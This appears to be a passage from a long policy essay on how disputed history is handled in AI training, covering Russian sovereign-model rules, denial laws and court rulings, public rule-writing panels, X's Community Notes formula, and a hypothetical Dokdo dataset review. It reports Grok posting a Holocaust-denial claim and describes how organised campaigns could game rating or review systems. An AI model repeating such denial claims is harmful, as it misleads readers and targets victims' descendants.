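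The law does not ban foreign models. The government can only reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, starting with state information systems, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). Many existing systems have until September 2032 to comply. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major models build on foreign ones. Testing a few thousand of a model's answers can't remove everything it learned from another developer's corpus.

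There is little evidence yet of how the system will treat disputed history. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, a strongly partisan Ukrainian account, reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT, the leading Russian models, give evasive answers about Crimea and the killings in Bucha. It adds that Russian nationalists attack the same models as too liberal because their answers don't plainly call the occupied regions Russian. If so, the values test could rule out evasive answers and require the official one, much as China's rules do. Russia may also export the resulting models. In June, Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that the state bank behind GigaChat was marketing "sovereign AI" to countries uneasy about the content of Western models.

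### Laws on denial and the limits courts set

Some democracies also make certain historical claims illegal. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 punishes people who contest the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal tried, and Germany punishes Holocaust denial that could disturb the public peace. The best argument for such laws is that Holocaust denial is rarely an honest mistake about evidence. Its promoters use it to accuse Jews of inventing the genocide, and it can lead to violence against people today.

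These laws already reach chatbots. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim among Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to their existing investigation of X. A company can't easily defend itself by blaming its model, but it is also hard to prove that anyone intended a statement the model generated.

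Elsewhere, governments have used similar laws to protect a falsehood. A 2014 Russian law on the "rehabilitation of Nazism" punishes knowingly false statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, 200,000 roubles for sharing an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, after secretly agreeing how to divide it.

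European courts have tried to distinguish between these uses. In the leading case, a Swiss court convicted Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, of racial discrimination for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland in 2005. In October 2015 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

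The judges held that they did not need to decide whether the killings were genocide and had no authority to make a binding ruling on it. They asked instead whether Switzerland had needed to punish Perinçek to protect Armenians. They found that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, that his words did not amount to a call for hatred, and that nothing in Switzerland suggested they would cause serious harm there. The court distinguished his case from Holocaust denial, which it treats as a form of antisemitic incitement, particularly in countries that lived through Nazism.

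Seven judges dissented, and the distinction has drawbacks. To many Armenians it suggests that their dead deserve less protection than others, and it makes the outcome depend on where somebody speaks as well as on what they deny. But the court separated the question of whether a claim is false from the question of whether the state may punish it, which governments like to merge.

French judges have also considered who established a historical fact. In 2012 the Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides that parliament had recognised, which in practice meant the Armenian genocide. In 2016 it upheld the Gayssot Act, which bans Holocaust denial, partly because a court rather than the legislature had ruled on the crimes. The distinction makes sense because a court hears evidence from both sides before it rules, but it leaves out any massacre whose perpetrators never stood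 trial.

The judgments do not stop a developer from having its model call the events of 1915 genocide, since nobody is fined because of the model's answer and Perinçek remains free to disagree. They would matter much more if a government tried to penalise a developer for an answer that contradicted an official account.

### Company discretion and state control

Competition limits the damage from one owner's opinions, which is an argument for company discretion. A reader who distrusts Grok can ask Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, and journalists and rival developers expose a company's failures. Competition helps less when the companies train on much the same web pages, and ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia show how one company's mistakes can turn up in another's answers. Readers also can't choose between accounts if they don't know a dispute exists.

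Governments are formally more accountable than developers, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. French and European judges have restrained legislators and prosecutors. People in Russia and China have no comparable way to remove those who set the tests. Even in the United States, a voter who disliked how an agency judged historical accuracy would also be choosing a president on many other grounds.

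Companies can act much faster than governments. xAI could withdraw an instruction within a day, while Russia's test questions would change at most once a year. Speed matters a lot for a plain error, such as a gas chamber described as a disinfection room, because there is no honest dispute to consider. On a contested claim, speed mainly helps whoever can reach the company first, which an owner can always do.

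One person or faction can take control of corrections whether a company or a government oversees them. One man's view of what counts as garbage could have set the direction of Grok's corpus, with no outside vote or appeal. But a government that controls the test affects every developer who needs its approval, and its critics may have no rival product to point to. A government writing the reference answers is therefore more dangerous than a company writing bad ones, at least where readers can still use several companies' models.

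Governments are more useful when they regulate how developers decide than when they rule on the history itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Bergmanis and colleagues cite that duty when they describe Tilde's sources and filters. The Act didn't require Tilde to adopt a particular account of what happened in Latvia in 1940. But because the company disclosed that it had deleted Russian documents on history, a Russian historian can now object to the deletion.

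## Public panels and agreement between opposed groups

A Russian historian who objects to Tilde's deletion still has to persuade Tilde. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried giving outsiders a say earlier, by asking members of the public what rules a model should follow. X and other social media companies display a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A developer could try either method on disputed history.

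### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a chatbot's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, although the organisers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes but did not meet or debate. The organisers removed duplicates and off-topic or offensive entries, which left 275 statements.

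The voting software, Polis, sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. It then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares. For example, a statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.475. The organisers set the cut-off at 0.723 only because that gave the public's list 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

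*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, because a statement that half of the smaller group rejected would fail however popular it was with the larger one. The objection is stronger for minorities too small to form a group of their own. A random sample of 1,002 Americans would include only a few people of Armenian descent, and the software would put them in one of the two large groups.

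Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their rules. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, but the public's set put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the evidence shows that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This single answer is weak evidence that a general rule chosen by the public can lead a model to state a fact that some people deny. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules.

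*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's more international version, in which more than 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI also had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the model agreed with the people about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

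Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched the participants' intent, and OpenAI concedes that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. The exercise changed the written rules, but a model's answers would change only once OpenAI trained or instructed it to follow them. In 2026 OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

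In both cases the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. Neither panel ruled on a historical claim, nor would it have been well placed to. A vote by 1,000 people on whether Popov invented radio would mostly measure what they had learned at school. A panel that hears evidence first could do better. The 99 members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners before they voted. But they depended on experts whom somebody else had selected, and a panel on Popov would too.

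### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes is X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a note needed only a simple majority to appear. In March 2022 the company, then called Twitter, switched to a rule known as bridging, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Under this rule, a note appears only if enough people with different points of view rate it helpful. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programmes, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out.

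The software never asks raters about their politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone, using a formula that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the generosity of rater u, since some people rate everything highly.
- i_n is how helpful note n seems once the software has allowed for the raters' viewpoints.
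- f_u is the rater's position on a line between two opposed viewpoints, with zero in the middle.
- f_n is the note's position on the same line.

The product f_u · f_n raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's values have the same sign, and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The software calculates the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave, keeping each value close to zero until there is enough evidence to move it.

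In the basic model described in X's published guide, a note qualifies when i_n reaches about 0.40 and f_n is fairly close to the middle of the line, between −0.5 and 0.5. The current system also requires a minimum number of helpful ratings and uses separate models for some topics and groups of users.

Suppose raters disagree about who invented radio, with Popov's supporters at +0.8 and Marconi's at −0.8. Let μ be 0.2 and i_u be 0 for every rater. Note A states that Popov invented radio and Marconi took the credit. Note B gives the dates of Popov's demonstration and Marconi's patent application.

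| Note | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating, Popov's supporters | Predicted rating, Marconi's supporters | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.26 | No |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 | Yes |

When Popov's supporters rate Note A, the sum is 0.2 + 0 + 0.10 + (0.8 × 0.70), or 0.86. For Marconi's supporters, the last term becomes −0.56 and the sum is −0.26. Nobody can give a negative rating, so this figure means firm rejection. Note A fails both tests because its i_n is too low and its f_n is too far from the middle.

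Majority opinion could have given the opposite result. If nine in ten raters supported Popov, Note A's average predicted rating would be 0.75 and Note B's 0.68. Under bridging, Popov's supporters can't get Note A displayed just by outnumbering the other side.

### Accuracy, delay and notes that never appear

The notes that X displays are fairly reliable, as far as researchers have been able to check. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, cite independent research that found high agreement between displayed notes and professional fact-checkers. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, limit the finding to some subjects. X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings so critics can audit them, which is more than any major AI developer does for its raters' judgements.

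However, most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed notes written up to March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, X displayed 12 per cent, classed 3 per cent as unhelpful and left the other 85 per cent undecided. Many of the undecided notes probably did not deserve to be shown. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, found that X was not showing 74 per cent of a sample of accurate notes (CCDH, 2024).

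The share of notes that X displays also depends on the subject. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had displayed 27.2 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, 12.6 per cent of those about Ukraine and Russia, and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Raters from both camps can easily agree about scams because hardly anyone defends them.

In early 2025, half of the notes that succeeded did so within about 15 hours of the original post. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas put the average wait that year at 14 days, Fortune (2025) reported. Both figures can be right, because a few very slow notes can raise the average far above the median. X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays, according to a submission published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. Two weeks is far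 too long to wait for a correction to a rumour, but the delay would hardly matter for a dataset that a developer plans to train on months later.

A shortage of raters would be a more serious problem for history. The median note in Greek had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. Greek notes appeared less often as a result. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the gap closed when they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings. A dispute about the Archbishopric of Ohrid, which matters mainly to Bulgarians and Macedonians, could easily attract too few raters to reach a result. The most active 1 per cent of raters cast 23 per cent of all ratings, so a few enthusiasts could have a lot of influence over a subject that most people ignore.

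Researchers disagree about whether a single line can represent the ways people differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's line matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. This reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 per cent. They also looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically. X had displayed 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the notes X did not display may have been worse. Goyal and colleagues warn that extra lines may pick up noise, because most raters have seen only a tiny fraction of the notes.

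### When one side rejects a true statement

In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. The Associated Press's automated feed had added some other candidates' votes a minute before Pratt's. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. The county's records were public, and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in the city called the claim false.

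DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that volunteers wrote 60 notes on 29 of these posts. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, but X displayed none of the 60, and the posts drew about 25 million views. Nearly all the notes had plenty of ratings and failed because raters disagreed. At least 13 of the accurate notes came from AI accounts, which X has allowed to write notes since late 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Writing more notes could not help when one camp would not accept their content. DiResta concludes that the system may be testing whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true.

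Suppose a note states that the Ottoman government deported its Armenians in 1915 and that mass killing followed. If people who accept this history stand at +0.8 and people who deny it at −0.8, the formula could give the note the same numbers as Note A, 0.86 and −0.26. It could also give those numbers to a slander that only one side believed. The software uses only the ratings, so it can't tell the two apart. An organised denial movement can therefore block an accurate note without producing any evidence.

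The rule also rewards evasive writing. A note saying that people of many faiths suffered in the Ottoman Empire during the First World War is true and would offend few raters. It would be much more likely to appear than the note about the deportations, but readers would learn much less from it.

Gold reports in *Musk's X is 'go-to platform' for antisemitism, study finds* that Elon Musk said in January 2024 that, with Community Notes, anyone pushing Holocaust denial on X could "immediately be corrected". CCDH later checked the 100 most-viewed posts denying or distorting the Holocaust in a year's sample and found a visible note on two. This shows that the promise of immediate correction was wrong, but it is weaker evidence against bridging than the Los Angeles case, because a post can lack a note either when raters disagree or when nobody writes one.

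A false statement can also be approved if both camps believe it. Turkey's governing party and its main opposition party both reject the word "genocide" for the events of 1915, so supporters of both might approve a note calling the genocide a foreign invention. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned in March 2026 that majority groups could agree on misleading notes that marginalise minorities. The Board advised Meta to keep the system out of countries in conflict and, at first, out of repressive countries and those with a history of large disinformation networks.

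Paid campaigns could also exploit the method. The software treats a new rater as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate that person's viewpoint, and a neutral rater's approval counts strongly in a note's favour. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of notes. In tests on 45 million ratings, their version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy and resisted simulated attacks better. But it still estimates quality from raters' judgments, so a true note that a whole camp sincerely rejects would still fail.

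### Choosing between accurate answers

A developer could ask opposed groups to choose between several answers instead of letting them veto one. Historians would first settle which facts every version must include. For Dokdo, those facts would be who administers the islands and who claims them. Korean and Japanese readers would then rate the versions, and the developer would use the one with the highest i_n, even if that score was below 0.40. A group that rejected every version would lose its influence over the wording and could not remove any of the required facts.

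This would suit questions such as whether "disputed" should appear in the first sentence or after an explanation of who controls the islands. Some wording questions may have no answer that both sides like. Many Koreans object even to the French name "Liancourt Rocks", so if every name scored low on its own, that would be a good reason to print both the Korean and Japanese names.

The developer would have to define the camps itself. The division X uses mostly follows domestic politics, so a South Korean conservative and a South Korean liberal might count as opponents although both regard Dokdo as Korean. A sentence that pleased both could pass as agreement between opposed groups even if no Japanese reader had approved it. Sampling the two countries in proportion to population would make the panel about 70 per cent Japanese, so equal numbers from each country would be fairer.

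Disputes with more than two sides need a different threshold. Under the Polis calculation, a statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The statement would therefore pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723 with three groups but fail with four, even though support within each group is the same.

A public panel is better suited to judging emphasis than fact, because emphasis depends largely on what readers think matters. Poland's government complained that the joint textbook gave the Catholic Church too little space, and historians have no special authority over how much would be enough. A panel of Germans and Poles could read a short and a long account of the Church, hear what each left out, and choose between them. The majority might still prefer to hear less about harm done to a small minority, so the historians who list the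 required facts should also specify which ones an answer may not leave until the end.

A rating system can also help a developer decide which disputes a model should mention. A statement with an extreme f_n divides raters, so historians could review a list of such statements to find possible disputes. They would still have to separate honest disagreements from denial, because both divide raters in the same way.

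Omissions are harder to find by rating, since people can rate only what they are shown. Stewart and colleagues note that bridging does not address this bias. Polis handles it better because participants can add their own statements. If an answer about radio named only Marconi, a Russian participant could propose that it mention Popov too. Italian participants might vote the proposal down, but the developer would know about the omission and could ask a historian whether Popov belonged in the answer.

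## One proposed dataset taken through each procedure

In this hypothetical case, a South Korean civic group offers a developer 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for post-training, in Korean, Japanese and English. The answers teach that Dokdo belongs to South Korea and that no dispute about it exists, which is roughly what Seo Kyungduk wanted from ChatGPT. The dates are right and the Korean is fluent, so the dataset would appeal to a developer short of good Korean text.

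### Four claims in one file

The developer has to separate the claims in the file before anyone rules on it. Suppose 1,600 pairs state that South Korea administers the islands, 400 that Japan claims them, 2,200 that South Korea has sovereignty over them, and 800 that no dispute exists.

South Korea administers the islands, and Japan's own complaint confirms this. In *Japan made proposals to refer the issue to the ICJ*, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat accuses South Korea of occupying them with no basis in international law, which implies that South Korea controls them. Japan also clearly claims the islands. It has repeated its claim in every defence white paper since 2005, most recently on 4 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea protests Japan's continued territorial claims to disputed islets* (2026).

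South Korea and Japan both claim sovereignty over the Dokdo/Takeshima islands. A legal comment, *Dokdo/Takeshima and Maritime Delimitation Between the Republic of Korea and Japan*, argues that the International Court of Justice would probably find that the islands belong to Korea, while the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute* sets out Japan's case. Scholars don't always side with their own government. In *The Dokdo/Takeshima Controversy between Korea and Japan*, Choe (2010) reviews a book in which the Japanese historian Naito Seichu criticises the Japanese foreign ministry's pamphlet on the islands.

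The claim that no dispute exists is false if "dispute" has its usual legal meaning. Schreuer (2008), in *What is a Legal Dispute?*, finds that courts generally recognize a dispute once the parties have stated opposing positions. In *Marshall Islands v. Pakistan* (2016), the International Court of Justice required the parties to "hold clearly opposite views" and found no dispute because Pakistan could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed its conduct. Japan and South Korea have protested to each other about Dokdo since the 1950s, so each knows that the other opposes its claim.

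Seoul has a practical reason to deny that a dispute exists. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Korean Government's Basic Position on Dokdo* that because there is no dispute, the islands are not a matter for negotiation or a court. Japan proposed going to the International Court of Justice in 1954, 1962 and 2012, and South Korea refused each time. Schreuer notes that parties sometimes deny a dispute to contest a court's jurisdiction. The civic group could reply that "no dispute" means only that Japan's claim has no merit. In that case, the 800 pairs repeat the claim about sovereignty and are contested for the same reason.

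Some pairs will be hard to sort because the question implies an answer to the dispute. Xinhua gives both names for the islands but mentions in passing that South Korea "restored its sovereignty" over them after Japanese colonial rule, which implies that they were Korean before it. A question about when Korea recovered Dokdo implies the same thing, even if its answer is only a date.

### Six ways of deciding

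Reviewers applying rules like Wikipedia's would probably accept the 2,000 pairs on administration and Japan's claim once each had a sound citation. They would attribute the argument for Korean sovereignty to the scholars and officials who make it, and reject the pairs denying a dispute. Checking the citations would take longer than a 30-day request for comment. At five minutes a pair, one person would need about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The group could capture the process by citing respectable books that don't support its answers, or by supplying most of the reviewers, since few people outside Korea can check a Korean source.

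An elected board's decision would depend on where its voters lived. A South Korean board would probably accept all 5,000 pairs, and a Japanese board would reject at least the 3,000 pairs about sovereignty and the absence of a dispute. Judging by California and Texas, either board would need about a year. Members could lose their seats by conceding anything to the other country, so nobody would have to deceive them to capture the board.

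A commission of Korean and Japanese historians would know the documents best. The Japan Times Weekly (2010) reported that the two sides kept bickering over the islands in the second round of the real commission. They did better where less was at stake. They agreed that rice farming and metallurgy had reached Japan from Korea, according to Jung, and the Korean members accepted that many Koreans had moved to Japan voluntarily for work during the war, according to The Japan Times' *Mutual understanding of history* (2010). A commission would probably accept the pairs on administration and Japan's claim, and write two signed accounts of sovereignty. The process could take three years. Either government could control the commission through appointments, and either team could block a change by refusing to sign.

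A developer acting alone could decide in an afternoon. It would probably decline the file, or keep the factual pairs and have its staff rewrite the others to fit its rule about balance. It answers to neither government but sells in both countries, so a threatened boycott could change its decision without anyone outside the company finding out.

Governments could decide just as fast because they already have official positions. When Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, renewed the claim in parliament in December 2025, South Korea's presidential office rejected it the same day, according to China Daily's *S. Korea reaffirms sovereignty over Dokdo against Japanese PM's claim* (2025). Presumably, Seoul would order the developer to use the whole file and Tokyo would forbid it. Either way, a party to the dispute would be judging it. An American agency buying the model would have no official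 answer to demand because, as Newsweek reports, the United States takes no position on sovereignty.

Equal numbers of Korean and Japanese raters could choose between wordings within weeks. Suppose 90 per cent of the Koreans and 85 per cent of the Japanese accepted a sentence stating that South Korean police are stationed on the islands and that Japan claims them. It would score 0.765 on the Polis calculation and pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. If 95 per cent of the Koreans and 5 per cent of the Japanese accepted "Dokdo is Korean territory", that sentence would score less than 0.05. The sentence denying that a dispute exists would probably fail too. But Japanese raters might reject "administers" and insist on "occupies", and either group could organise to block an accurate sentence.

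| Procedure | Competence | Independence | Hearing | Published reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-and-conduct rules | Good on sources, weaker on original documents | Good if reviewers come from many countries | Anyone who learns the rules | Full public record | New discussion of content; appeals against bans |
| Elected board | Depends on its advisers | Poor, since it answers to one public | Good for its own citizens | Public debates and votes | Courts, mostly on procedure; the next election |
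| Two-sided commission | Best of the six | Each team has ties to one country | Mostly scholars | Long signed papers | Only if both governments agree to another round |
| Developer alone | Varies | Free of both governments but open to commercial pressure | None required | Rare | None |
| Government order | Depends on its officials | None, if the government is a party | At the government's discretion | Often just the official position | Courts, where they can overrule the government |
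| Cross-group agreement | Poor on facts, good on wording | Fair if both countries have equal numbers | Raters from both publics | Scores without arguments | New ratings |

### A combined procedure

A developer could combine the strongest parts of these procedures, starting with disclosure. The group would fill in a datasheet, a form that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It covers a dataset's purpose, funding, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses and maintenance. The group would have to name its donors, including any ministry, and the people who wrote the answers.

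A provenance record would then link each answer to its sources. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes such links using entities, activities and agents. For example, the record might show that a named translator (the agent) translated (the activity) a Korean imperial ordinance of 1900 (the entity), and that answer 3,112 relies on the translation. Datasheets and PROV records contain only what people declare, so the developer would check a random sample against the originals, and refuse the whole file if the group had hidden a sponsor.

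Next, two reviewers who read Korean and Japanese would independently sort the pairs by kind of claim. Pairs that state plain facts would need only a citation check. The reviewers would return pairs that deny that a dispute exists, and the group could resubmit them as statements of Seoul's position. Contested pairs, and any the reviewers had sorted differently, would go to experts.

The developer would pay two specialists who had published opposite conclusions about sovereignty, and a chair from a third country. Scholarly associations would nominate all three. Choosing one Korean and one Japanese expert would not be enough, because a Japanese expert who shared Naito's criticisms might not defend Japan's case. The experts would argue over particular sentences, as Shiva Bajpai and Michael Witzel did in California. For instance, the ordinance of 1900 names an island, Seokdo, which South Korea's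 government identifies as Dokdo. Japan's government doubts this. If the group's translation used only "Dokdo", the experts could restore "Seokdo" and add who identifies it as Dokdo.

The experts would sign a list of agreed facts and write separate statements on the rest. The chair could keep a well-documented fact on the list even if one expert refused to sign, so that neither side had a veto.

### The trial

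The developer would then make four copies of its model. It would leave the first unchanged, train the second on the file as submitted, and train the third on the revised file. It would train the fourth on an equal number of ordinary answers about other subjects, to measure how much extra training on any subject changes the model.

People who had not seen the file would write 30 questions about the islands, and translators would put each into Korean, Japanese and English. English is a useful control because no English-speaking country claims the islands. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) also used English as a control, although English-speaking countries are parties to some of the disputes it covers.

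A question's form matters as well as its language. Kim and Kim asked Bllossom 8B, a small Korean model, about Dokdo in four languages and four forms. Of its 16 replies, 12 took Korea's side, one took Japan's, and three were neutral or unusable. Across all the disputes they tested, open questions got the most evasive replies. Models more often took a side when told to judge as a historian, to answer true or false, or to choose a country. But Kim and Kim collected only one reply to each question, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

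The trial would ask each question ten times in each of the four forms. In the true-or-false form, half the statements would name South Korea as the owner and half Japan, in case the model tends to answer "true" to everything. Thirty questions in four forms, asked ten times each, give 1,200 replies per language, or 3,600 per copy across three languages.

With 1,200 replies from each of two copies, chance could produce a difference of about 4 percentage points. The actual margin would be wider because replies to the same question tend to be alike. The developer should therefore set its pass marks before seeing any results. In all three languages, the copy trained on the revised file should be at least as likely as the unchanged copy to state who administers the islands and who claims them. It should not treat sovereignty as settled in either country's favour more often than the unchanged copy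 does, beyond what chance would explain. Korean and Japanese raters would score a random sample without knowing which copy wrote each reply.

Another 100 questions would cover subjects outside the file, because narrow datasets can shift a model's answers on unrelated topics. Some should concern other territories, including the Senkaku Islands, where Japan is the state that denies there is a dispute. Others should cover the "comfort women", Korean and Japanese politics, and everyday subjects such as cooking and medicine. If these answers shifted only in the copy trained on the original file, the experts' revisions probably removed the cause of the shift.

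### Reasons, review and appeal

The developer would publish the datasheet, its decision on each group of pairs, the experts' statements and the trial results. It would then wait 30 days for objections before training the model it meant to release.

European law would not require this much. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, but a developer has to name a private dataset from an outside group only if the dataset is already publicly known. Otherwise, the developer can describe it in general terms. It doesn't have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a Japanese reader could study a fully compliant summary without learning that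 the 5,000 pairs existed. The developer could link to the datasheet in the template's optional fields for further information.

Reviewers would revisit the decision twelve months after release or before the next major model, whichever came first. They would look for new documents or rulings and check whether the group's disclosures had been honest. Anyone affected could appeal sooner by presenting new evidence or identifying a fault in the procedure.

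The developer should not be able to remove the people who hear appeals, and a contract should require it to follow their rulings. The European Commission only encourages developers and people with a legitimate interest to try mediation or other existing remedies. If an appeal succeeded after release, a standing instruction could apply the correction until the next round of training.

### Speed, organised groups and manipulation

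With several reviewers, the whole procedure might take four months. That is too slow for correcting a wrong date, so plain errors should skip the experts and the 30-day wait. If the model's current answer on a contested claim is badly one-sided, the developer can use a standing instruction until the review ends. The number of cases could be a bigger problem. Two hundred proposals a year would require 400 opposed experts and 200 chairs, and the developer would soon have to choose which disputes should get them.

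The procedure also favours organised groups. Few families or retired teachers could write 5,000 pairs and a datasheet, so the developer should also accept a single claim with a single document. It should invite the other side to respond and pay for expert help if that side has no money. These measures would make each review fairer, but organised groups would still bring most of the disputes reviewed. To offset this, the developer could reserve some reviews for subjects that nobody had raised and let historians choose them.

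Publishing the rules would help manipulators too. A campaign could copy the form of a good datasheet or submit the same material under five names. Keeping the trial questions secret until the decision, then replacing them, would stop a group from writing pairs to fit them. More subtly, the civic group might include the 800 pairs denying a dispute so that reviewers could reject them and feel fair in accepting the 2,200 on sovereignty. Reviewers can resist this by judging each claim on its evidence instead of looking for a midpoint between the file and its critics.

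### Adding context through retrieval

The developer could also leave the model's weights unchanged and have its software retrieve a short, labelled set of documents whenever someone asks about the islands. The set could include both governments' statements and the experts' list of facts. Corrections would be quick, and the documents could not affect the model's answers on unrelated topics such as cooking.

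The choice of languages would matter. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave several models Wikipedia passages with questions about disputed territories. When the passages were only in the language of the question, GPT-4o's answers agreed between languages 77.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 79.9 per cent without passages. With passages in English and all the claimants' languages, agreement rose from 64.2 to 78.7 per cent for Command-R, the least consistent model. Command-R's tendency to favour the country whose language the question was in fell from 28.7 to 5.9 on the paper's scale. These models are now old, and they sometimes interpreted the same passages in line with their existing biases.

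Retrieval has no effect when a chatbot answers without searching, or when someone runs a downloaded model offline. It also falls outside the mandatory part of the European summary, so the developer could choose whether to disclose the documents and who supplied them.

Retrieval is probably the better choice for this file. Leading models have very likely already learned who administers Dokdo and who claims it, so training on the 5,000 pairs would mostly teach them a position on sovereignty. But if the unchanged copy in the trial often got the basic facts wrong without searching, the developer would have good reason to train on the 2,000 factual pairs.
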